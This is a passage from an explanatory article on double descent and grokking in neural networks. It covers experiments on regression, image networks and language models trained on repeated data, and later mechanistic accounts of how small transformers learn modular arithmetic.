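to the error, where v is the feature's variance, b its true coefficient and η the step size. The first part shrinks as the model learns the feature, and the second grows as it fits noise. Their sum is U-shaped, and the U reaches its lowest point sooner if v is large.

In one example, two features matter equally, but one has a variance of 1 and the other 0.0225, so the model learns the first about 44 times faster. The first feature's contribution to the error is already rising when the second's begins to fall steeply, so the total error falls, rises and falls again. A larger step size for the slow feature makes both contributions reach their minimum at the same time, which removes the peak and gives a lower minimum total error.

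Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same remedy on a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet18, both trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The final layer learned faster than the convolutional layers in the first network, and the later layers learned faster than the early ones in the ResNet18. Using smaller steps for the faster layers removed the double descent in both. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* lists this technique among the useful by-products of research on double descent.

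The experiments show that the relative speed of the layers matters, but they don't rule out a role for EMC, since different step sizes also change what a network can fit by a given epoch. The regression result is harder to reconcile with the 2019 account, because the error falls a second time even though the model has too few coefficients ever to fit its noisy training set. Heckel and Yilmaz also found that variance in the five-layer network rose throughout training, whereas in theories of the model-size peak it rises and then falls.

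Later papers, including *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024), have tried to combine the two explanations. The question was still not fully settled in 2026, when *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* examined individual neurons in small networks. In one network, a single neuron became far more active than the rest around the start of the second descent, at about 7,000 epochs.

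### Two ways of adding parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) questioned the horizontal axis of the graphs by reexamining Belkin and colleagues' experiments on methods other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. Once it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. The second descent began exactly at this switch. When Curth and colleagues switched earlier, the peak moved or disappeared.

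Linear regression has a less obvious switch. Above the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, so the number of fitted coefficients stays at n and further features only improve the combinations. By varying the number of fitted coefficients and the number of features separately, Curth and colleagues could move the peak away from g = 1 or create several peaks.

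They also proposed measuring complexity by the effective number of parameters. In all these methods a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. In the regression example it equals n × g/(1 − g) below the threshold and n/(g − 1) above it. A model with ten features per example (g = 10) has about n/9 effective parameters, fewer than the n it has at g = 0.5. With this measure on the horizontal axis, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

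The sum of squared weights also determines how much label noise gets into a prediction, so the new measure is effectively a measure of variance. The peak in the regression example is a peak in variance, which makes the folding less surprising. The experiments that moved the peak are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the new measure. They show that a peak need not sit at the interpolation threshold.

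Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks for future work. Their critique doesn't directly explain the 2019 experiments, which varied only the width of a network, with no visible switch between two ways of adding parameters. The 2019 work had also already replaced parameter counts with EMC as its measure of complexity. But for very wide models, EMC keeps rising because the models can fit ever more data, while the effective number of parameters can fall because their predictions depend less on any one label.

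### Language models that see their data once

Most large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, and they have far too few parameters to memorize it all. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter.

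They then compared this capacity with the amount of information in the training set. Test loss worsened as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it, both for random strings and for real text. This is the same effect of adding data that was reported in 2019, but with the threshold measured in bits.

The same measure may explain why the peak doesn't show up in ordinary training. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Even allowing for how well text compresses, the model is far below the size needed to memorize its data, and in that range classical statistics also predicts that larger models will do better.

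### Language models that repeat their data

Repeating some of the training data can allow a model to reach the threshold. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes models trained on text that was partly repeated many times and otherwise not repeated. At certain repetition rates, when repeats made up 90% of the training data, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. When repeats made up 50%, test loss showed a long plateau instead of a peak. Both the peak and the plateau occurred as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, as the 2019 hypothesis would predict.

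The effect also occurs when the whole dataset repeats. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), co-written by Boaz Barak from the 2019 study, models trained on 100 million tokens got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved. The researchers left most of these runs out when fitting their scaling law, because in its formula loss falls steadily with more epochs.

Recent experiments mostly show loss falling and then rising as training continues, with no second descent. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss was lowest at epoch 16, then rose through epoch 100. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean text that did best within about five epochs, then got much worse until training ended at epoch 32. *A Scaling Theory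 of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) puts the low point at 9 to 14 epochs for a fixed model size, and earlier for larger models. Longer training might have produced a second descent in some of these runs, but that descent would have had to reverse a large rise in loss before it was useful.

A similar pattern appears as models grow. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that learn to fill in masked text. It reports that, for a fixed amount of data, final validation loss falls and then rises as model size increases. Only a minority of runs showed double descent.

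Regularization helps here too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of epochs for each. They then tuned the weight decay as well, which took it as high as 3.2, and loss fell steadily with size:

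loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Kim and colleagues point out that this agrees with the theory of double descent in regression. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their estimate of the overfitting caused by repetition by about 70%.

Averaging the predictions of several models also reduces variance, and it worked even better. Kim and colleagues estimate that averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would give a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. After they retuned the individual models for averaging, the estimate fell to 3.27. The best settings used more epochs and less weight decay, so each model overfitted more.

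### Which of the 2019 claims have held

The peak in test error as models grow is well established for training with little regularization. Mathematicians can derive it for regression. Tuned weight decay largely removes it in the image networks where the 2019 study found it. More data can also raise test error near the threshold, and Morris and colleagues have extended this finding to small language models.

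Double descent also occurs over training time, but the 2019 explanation for it is in doubt. Language models trained on repeated data often overfit and do not recover before training ends.

The most general claim, that any increase in complexity helps once a model is far enough past the threshold, has held up least well. Hastie and colleagues found that in the misspecified regression model with independent features, risk eventually rises again as the number of features grows. That doesn't refute a hypothesis about neural networks, but it means passing the threshold is not enough to make larger models better.

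## Grokking (2021-2022): the experiments

Alethea Power, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra wrote the grokking study. It began, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), when Burda and Edwards were trying to find out how many sums a language model has to see before it can add any two numbers. Their first models memorized the sums they saw and got new ones wrong.

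### A forgotten training run

Burda and Edwards then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. When they came back, the models could add pairs of numbers that were not in the training set. Power, who led the team, told a similar story at a conference in San Francisco in September 2022. "We got lucky," Power said, "And by lucky, I mean forgetful," as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). In Power's version, the one team member training the network went on vacation without stopping the run, and automatic tests alerted the others to the network's unexpected accuracy.

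The team called the effect grokking. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined the word "grok" for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

The team discovered grokking by accident, after choosing a small network to answer a question about arithmetic. The paper's reasons for using a small network therefore explain only why the team kept working at that size after the discovery. The small size may also have made the discovery possible, since a forgotten run of a model like GPT-3 would have tied up many machines and someone would presumably have stopped it.

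The team first presented the work on May 7, 2021, at ICLR's one-day Math-AI workshop, *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) limited submissions to four pages plus appendices and did not treat acceptance as formal publication. Its *Schedule* (2021) gave speaking slots to three other papers, so the grokking paper appeared only in the virtual poster session. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* lists Edwards as first author, while the paper itself lists Power first.

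Rohin Shah's *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, summarized the grokking results months before the team posted the paper, with the same abstract, on the preprint server arXiv in January 2022.

### The task

Each experiment used one operation on a finite set of symbols. All possible equations a ∘ b = c form a table with a row for each a and a column for each b. Power and colleagues picked a fraction of the entries at random for training and kept the rest for validation. They compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

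A miniature version with five symbols and five hidden entries might look like this:

| a ∘ b | b = k | b = m | b = r | b = t | b = w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = k** | t | k | ? | r | m |
| **a = m** | k | m | r | ? | w |
| **a = r** | w | r | k | m | ? |
| **a = t** | r | t | m | ? | k |
| **a = w** | ? | w | t | k | r |

A person can fill the gaps by looking for patterns. Combining a symbol with m seems to leave it unchanged, so m ∘ t should be t. The order of the two symbols doesn't seem to matter, and r ∘ k is w, so k ∘ r should also be w. Each complete row would contain every symbol once, so t ∘ t should be w. These guesses are all correct, because the table shows addition modulo 5, with m, t, w, k and r standing for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2.

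Each number is a separate token and the network never sees its digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 13 follows 12. The network can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it appears. If the network only memorizes the visible entries, its accuracy on the hidden ones should be close to chance.

Most of the tables in the experiments used arithmetic modulo 97, where 32 + 77 gives 12, the remainder when 109 is divided by 97. A random guess is right about 1% of the time. For division, a ∘ b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. Division by 0 has no answer, so the division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations.

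The other tables used the permutation group S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In the basic version, a ∘ b is the rearrangement that results from carrying out a and b in succession. This table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, and the order of a and b usually matters.

### Network and training

The network was a GPT-style transformer with two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters. The training loss measured only the prediction of the answer c.

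In most experiments the researchers trained for 100,000 steps with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that applies weight decay as a separate operation. At each step, every weight w changes as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η × (Adam's adjustment)

Here η is the step size and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step first shrinks every weight by 0.1%. A weight that receives no gradient from the training loss therefore loses about 63% of its value in 1,000 steps. A weight decay of 1 is strong regularization, ten times the usual setting for language models.

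Each training step used up to 512 equations. When the training set was half of the division table, or 4,656 equations, the network went through all of it about every nine steps. A run of 100,000 steps therefore made about 11,000 passes through the data, compared with at most 4,000 for the image networks in the double descent study.

### The million-step run

The paper's best-known graph shows accuracy on division modulo 97, with half the table used as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000, after roughly 110,000 passes through the data.

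Power and colleagues chose the conditions for this run to emphasize the delay. They used plain Adam with no weight decay and allowed ten times the usual number of steps, so the graph shows an extreme case. Delayed generalization was typical for all the operations when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could generalize in the allotted number of steps. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose at closer to the same time.

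For comparison, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. The gap in the million-step run was about 200 times that minimum.

The graph also makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the interval from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is the same width as the interval from 1,000 to 10,000. The rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy took up most of the steps in the run.

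In some experiments, validation loss fell a second time, as in double descent over training time. Power and colleagues thought the two effects might be distinct because their second descent came long after training loss first became very small, in some cases tens of thousands of epochs later, and because validation accuracy did not fall and then recover.

### Less data means longer training

The experiments on S5 measured how the delay depends on the amount of data. For each training fraction, the researchers recorded the median number of steps until validation accuracy first reached 99%. When the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased this time by 40 to 50%.

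The "1%" could mean one percent of the whole table or one percent of the training set. Shah took it as one percentage point of the table, which is 144 equations, and the arithmetic supports this reading. Training on 25% of the table instead of 30% would then take roughly five to eight times as long (1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵). On the other reading, it would take more than 400 times as long, and the slower runs would not have finished within any budget the team used.

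The number of steps needed to memorize the training set stayed between about 1,000 and 10,000, and generally fell as the set shrank because there was less to memorize. Smaller training sets therefore widened the gap between memorizing and generalizing, since memorization generally came earlier and generalization came later.

Within a certain range, networks trained on less data took longer to train but still reached 100% accuracy, whereas less data usually makes a network less accurate. The researchers describe this as a way to trade computation for data, and suggest testing whether it works on other datasets. If it did, it would benefit a company that already trains on most of the available text. So far, though, language models that repeat their training data have mostly overfitted.

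These measurements also partly answer Burda and Edwards's original question of how many examples a model needs before it can do arithmetic. The number depends on how long the model trains.

### Easy and hard operations

The team tried twelve operations, nine modulo 97 and three on S5, with three runs at each of many training fractions.

Symmetric operations, in which a ∘ b always equals b ∘ a, tended to need less data than similar operations without this property. For example, addition needed less than subtraction, and x² + xy + y² needed less than x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suggest that the transformer's design may be partly responsible. A transformer receives the order of the tokens separately from the tokens themselves, so it can easily learn a symmetric rule by ignoring the order.

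Symmetry also makes partial success easier. If half of an addition table is in the training set, about half of the remaining entries also appear there with their operands swapped, so a network that learned only that order doesn't matter could get close to 50% on validation. Division modulo 97 has no such shortcut, which makes the rise from chance in the million-step run easier to interpret.

Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, although people find modular division much harder. A fact from number theory explains this. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and dividing powers means subtracting exponents:

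5ⁱ / 5ʲ = 5ⁱ⁻ʲ

Every nonzero number modulo 97 can be written as a power of 5, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents. The exponents repeat after 96, so the division table for these numbers is the subtraction table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network is given only arbitrary symbols, so the two tables are equivalent as training data. Their matching data requirements are a useful check that the symbols didn't reveal which operation was used.

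One operation divided x by y if y was odd and subtracted y from x otherwise. No simple algebraic structure describes the whole table, but the network still generalized, so grokking doesn't require such a structure.

The network failed to generalize on some other operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized its training set but did not generalize within the usual budget of 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The rule is definite and easy to apply, but the network fit the data as if it were random. A longer run might have succeeded, since the run on division without weight decay needed ten times as many steps.

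### Weight decay and other interventions

The team returned to S5 and varied the training procedure to find out what helps a network generalize. They tried training on small batches and on the whole training set at every step, using larger and smaller step sizes, and training with and without dropout, added random noise or weight decay. For each variant, they measured how accuracy on the hidden entries depended on the share of the table used for training.

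Weight decay had by far the largest effect, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other interventions. One possible reason is that rules of this kind suit networks whose weights are close to zero. To test this, the researchers shrank the weights toward their random starting values instead. This also helped, but less, so they concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit.

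Random noise also helped, whether it came from small batches or was added to the weights or updates. The step size needed careful tuning, because the networks generalized only when it was within a range of about a factor of ten.

Later experiments have also found that weight decay is important. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) identifies it as the dominant factor, but only within a narrow range, with both weaker and stronger settings doing worse. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found the same dependence in a model that learned addition modulo 10 with about 12,000 parameters, far fewer than the network in the original study. At a weight decay of 0.1, all ten runs grokked.

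### Wrong answers in the training set

Power and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn the rule while memorizing exceptions to it. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other randomly chosen equations, which is similar to the label noise in the double descent study.

The networks could still generalize when some of the training answers were wrong, up to a point. Every run reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, and the number of wrong answers had little effect on how long this took. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had only a small effect on generalization, although that is at least 7% of the training set even for the largest table. Shah reports that grokking mostly stopped at 2,000.

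The researchers took this as evidence that the network has far more capacity than it needs to memorize its data. A rough calculation supports this. Choosing one of 97 answers takes about 6.6 bits, so the 4,656 training answers in the division run contain about 31,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network's 400,000 parameters could hold about 1.4 million bits. The network is tiny next to GPT-3, but it has ample capacity to memorize its training set without finding the rule, so the fact that it eventually finds the rule needs an explanation.

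Quanta Magazine describes a University of Maryland team that also trained a simple network on data with errors. After grokking, that network gave correct answers even for the training entries that had wrong ones, rather than learning a mixture of the rule and the exceptions.

### Flat regions and circles

Power and colleagues looked for differences between networks that had generalized and networks that had not. One candidate was sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many researchers suspect that networks in flat regions, where small changes barely raise the loss, generalize better.

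The team trained many copies of the network on S5 from different random starts and stopped when about half had reached high validation accuracy. Sharpness and validation accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80, so the networks that had generalized were mostly in flatter regions. This result is preliminary, comes from one dataset, and doesn't show whether a network reaches a flat region before it generalizes or as a result of generalizing.

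The pictures of the trained networks attracted more attention. A network's last layer has a list of weights for each symbol it can output. The researchers plotted these lists as points in two dimensions, using a standard method that places similar lists close together. For addition modulo 97, the numbers formed a circle, though not in counting order. The pattern showed up when the researchers drew a line from each number to the one 8 greater.

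Addition modulo 97 has the structure of a circle, since counting up from 96 leads back to 0, but the network had seen only equations made of unrelated symbols. For S5, the points fell into clusters that match known subdivisions of the group. These structures were clearer in networks trained with weight decay. Only some networks showed them, so a circle is not a reliable sign of grokking. Plots of this kind can also distort distances. But circles and known subdivisions are unlikely to appear by accident, and they suggested that the networks had found something better than a lookup table. The paper did not explain how the network uses the circle to add, which became a main subject of later research.

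### Why the experiments were small

Unlike the double descent paper, the grokking paper explicitly argues for working on a small scale, because anyone can quickly reproduce the experiments on a single graphics processor, which makes them a convenient testbed for theories of generalization. It also says that the unusual behavior is much more pronounced than on natural data, such as photographs or ordinary text.

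The first two reasons are about cost, which is easy to estimate. A step with 512 equations of five tokens processes 2,560 tokens, so by the rule for transformers a run of 100,000 steps takes about

6 × 393,216 × 2,560 × 100,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs

GPT-3's training took about 500 million times as much compute, and still about 50 million times as much as the million-step run. Actual training times are longer than the compute alone would require, because a tiny network leaves most of a graphics processor idle.

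Each run took little compute, so the team could try twelve operations at many training fractions, three times each, then vary the training procedure. They could also continue training for a thousand times as long as memorization takes, which would have been impractical with a large language model even for OpenAI. *Learning After Overfitting*, a summary for machine learning practitioners, justifies the small scale entirely on these grounds, calling small models more practical and "equally revealing". But it also compares the setup to a petri dish and asks whether the effect holds for "life-size" models and datasets. That doubt is sounder than the claim that small models are equally revealing, since nobody had yet compared the two scales.

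The experiments' low cost benefits outsiders even more than OpenAI. OpenAI released its code, and the instructions are one command to install it and one to start training. A university group could therefore check or try to refute the results, which it could not do for most of OpenAI's research.

The third reason is clarity. Networks that classify handwritten digits also train quickly on one processor, but they would have shown grokking much less clearly. *Omnigrok* (2023) describes later attempts to produce grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. The effect did occur, but it was relatively weak and needed a slightly non-standard setup. Someone training an ordinary digit classifier in 2021 could have left it running for weeks without noticing anything unusual.

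Equation tables separate memorizing from generalizing more clearly than natural data does. The correct rule is known exactly and the data contain no errors, so a network can score 100%, while one that has only memorized scores close to 1% on the tables without symmetry. The researchers also know every equation in a table, so they can easily control the amount of data. Power and colleagues call their datasets a "smaller, more tractable playground" than the natural data in the double descent study.

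The same clarity limits what the results can show about other networks. Mikhail Belkin, whose team named double descent, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that neural networks now perform. Few of those tasks have a short, exact rule that covers every case. Power and colleagues say that even in an earlier collection of generated mathematical problems, including arithmetic and differentiation, most are too involved to show these effects because a network would need an extremely large number of examples to master them.

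All of these reasons apply to the size of the dataset more than to the size of the network, and the paper doesn't argue separately for using 400,000 parameters. The two sizes can vary independently. Researchers still use the table of equations as a shared test for theories, but they have easily replaced the network that first learned it. For example, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes models with up to 85 million parameters, trained on the same kind of tables modulo 97. It attributes its standard network of four layers and eight heads to Power and colleagues, who used two layers and four heads.

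## How later researchers explained grokking

Power and colleagues saw that a trained network had arranged numbers in a circle, but they did not explain how it used the circle to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the whole calculation in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

They could do this because their network was even smaller than OpenAI's, which let them examine every neuron. It had one layer, 512 neurons and about 197,000 parameters by the standard formula. They trained it on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, about 3,830 equations, with a weight decay of 1. The network memorized these equations quickly and generalized after roughly 10,000 epochs.

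### How the network adds

Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number n becomes the angle 2πkn/p, where p is the modulus, so counting from 0 up to p goes around the circle k times.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. If w stands for 2πk/p, the calculation has three steps:

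1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output layer uses those two values to give every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)).

Steps 2 and 3 rely on identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

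sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

In the last line, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so the network can store them in its output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

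For example, take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. At k = 1, the answer c = 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1, and c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7), or about 0.62. Adding more frequencies widens the gap:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
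| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The extra frequencies matter more when p is large. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is 1.4 and the correct answer's is 5.

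Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the test loss fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had been slightly harmful. When they instead blocked the directions in which the neurons carry those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from random guessing.

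The same scheme probably explains the circle that appeared in the OpenAI study when the researchers connected numbers that differ by 8. At frequency 12 modulo 97, such numbers are neighbors on the circle, because 12 × 8 = 96 is one step short of a full turn.

### Other algorithms for the same table

Every network that Nanda and colleagues trained successfully with weight decay used a version of this algorithm, though the frequencies differed between runs. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and co-authors call it the "clock" algorithm and show that small changes to a network's design or starting values can lead the network to learn a different one, which they call the "pizza" algorithm.

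The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, and that line identifies the answer. If the two points are nearly opposite, their midpoint is close to the center and the signal is weak, so the network needs other frequencies for those pairs. Some networks used several algorithms at once.

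Researchers also disagree about how networks combine permutations, even when the networks are tiny and perfectly accurate. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) mentions one team that extended the trigonometric account to permutations and another that disputed some of the first team's findings. The second team proposed an algorithm based on cosets, the subdivisions of the group that appeared as clusters in OpenAI's plots.

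### Progress before the jump in accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in versions saved earlier in training. They defined two measures. Restricted loss, calculated with only those frequencies left in the output, falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. Excluded loss, calculated on the training data with those frequencies removed, rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memorized answers.

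These measures divided the main run into three phases:

- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400):** Training loss and excluded loss both fell, so the network was fitting its data without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400):** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000):** Weight decay removed the memorized answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

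The network was therefore improving steadily for thousands of epochs before its test accuracy rose. Test accuracy stayed low because the memorizing part of the network was still interfering with its answers to new equations. It jumped when this interference became weak enough, after the circuit had formed.

The measures work only in hindsight, because the researchers had to finish training the network and analyze it to learn which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work, and they doubted it would carry over to larger models without automation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely.

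Their other runs show how much grokking depends on the size of the table. Networks that trained on 60% or more of the table modulo 113 generalized immediately, and networks that trained on 10% or 20% did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Modulo 401, where 30% of the table is about 48,000 equations, the researchers could not produce a delay at any weight decay they tried. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) similarly reports that fewer model sizes grokked consistently as p grew, and that at 193, 197 and 199 no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. With much larger tables, the OpenAI team might therefore have seen no delay at all.

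### Weights that start too large

The three phases describe what happens during the delay. They don't explain why it lasts so long, and researchers have proposed several causes.

*Omnigrok*, by Ziming Liu and two co-authors at MIT, attributes the delay in generalization to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks with this norm fixed at different values and plotted the loss against it. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its lowest values in a narrow range of norms. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but it generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range.

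If weight decay removes a fraction γ of each weight per step, the time this takes is about

delay ≈ ln(starting norm / target norm) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay, and the researchers confirmed this in a small artificial task. For modular addition, though, the formula predicts too short a delay. Nanda and colleagues' settings shrank the weights by 0.1% per step, so a norm twice the target should reach it in about 700 steps, but their network took more than ten times as long. One reason may be that the formula ignores any effect the training loss has on the weights once the network has fit its data.

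The best evidence for the account is that the MIT team used it to produce grokking on ordinary data. They trained a network on only 1,000 handwritten digits, with larger starting weights than usual, and its test accuracy improved long after it had fit the training set. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights made six times larger, overfit within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. The team also nearly eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task by holding the weight norm at a small value.

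*Omnigrok* offers a reason why arithmetic tables produce grokking even with normal starting weights. Until the network finds a good way to represent the numbers, it has to treat each pair as a separate case, which requires large weights and doesn't help it with new pairs. A digit classifier with poor features can still classify about 95% of its test images correctly, so it has less room to improve dramatically.

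### Competition between two circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at what the weights compute as well as how large they are.

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and training rewards it for giving the right answer a much higher logit than the others. Larger weights produce larger logits, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In their account, grokking requires a memorizing circuit that the network learns quickly and a more efficient generalizing circuit that it learns slowly. Once both exist, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

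The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every new example, whereas a general rule covers new examples without them. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and a network trained on less data than that should memorize. Varma and colleagues confirmed the difference in weights by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit.

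They then predicted that a network that has grokked would lose the rule if it continued training on too little data. They call this effect ungrokking, and as far as they knew, no one had reported it. They trained networks on the whole table modulo 113 until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset of the same equations. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, which they had also predicted, because weight decay penalizes both circuits by the same rule.

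Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might both influence the network's output, causing delayed but imperfect generalization. To look for this "semi-grokking", the team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations each. At least six showed it clearly, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs. The theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it, so this result is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is. The experiment was practical only because the networks were very small.

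Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence that the two kinds of circuit can exist side by side. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, they trained simple networks on modular addition with 35% of the training answers wrong. Without regularization, the networks memorized the wrong answers and still solved new equations almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the neurons with the least periodic weights, the networks forgot the wrong answers but kept the rule. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect.

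Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

### Growing confidence and rounding errors

Prieto and colleagues, at Imperial College London, trace the delay to the way networks compute their loss. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss for such networks, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer.

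Once a network has memorized its training set, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its logits, without learning anything. For example, if it gives the right answer a logit of 2 and each of two wrong answers a logit of 0, the right answer has a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Doubling every logit raises the probability to 0.96 and cuts the loss to 0.04, but the network still chooses the same answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, the updates mostly scaled up the existing weights, especially in the last layers.

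Eventually the computer's limited precision becomes a problem. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves it unchanged. So when the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 16, the computer rounds both the loss and the signal for strengthening the right answer to exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their experiments without weight decay, generalization stopped when collapse began, sometimes before test accuracy had improved at all.

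They tested the explanation in several ways:

- Using 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further.
- Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without weight decay, even though the weight norm increased substantially.
- Removing the part of each update that merely scales the weights eliminated the delay. With this change, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps.

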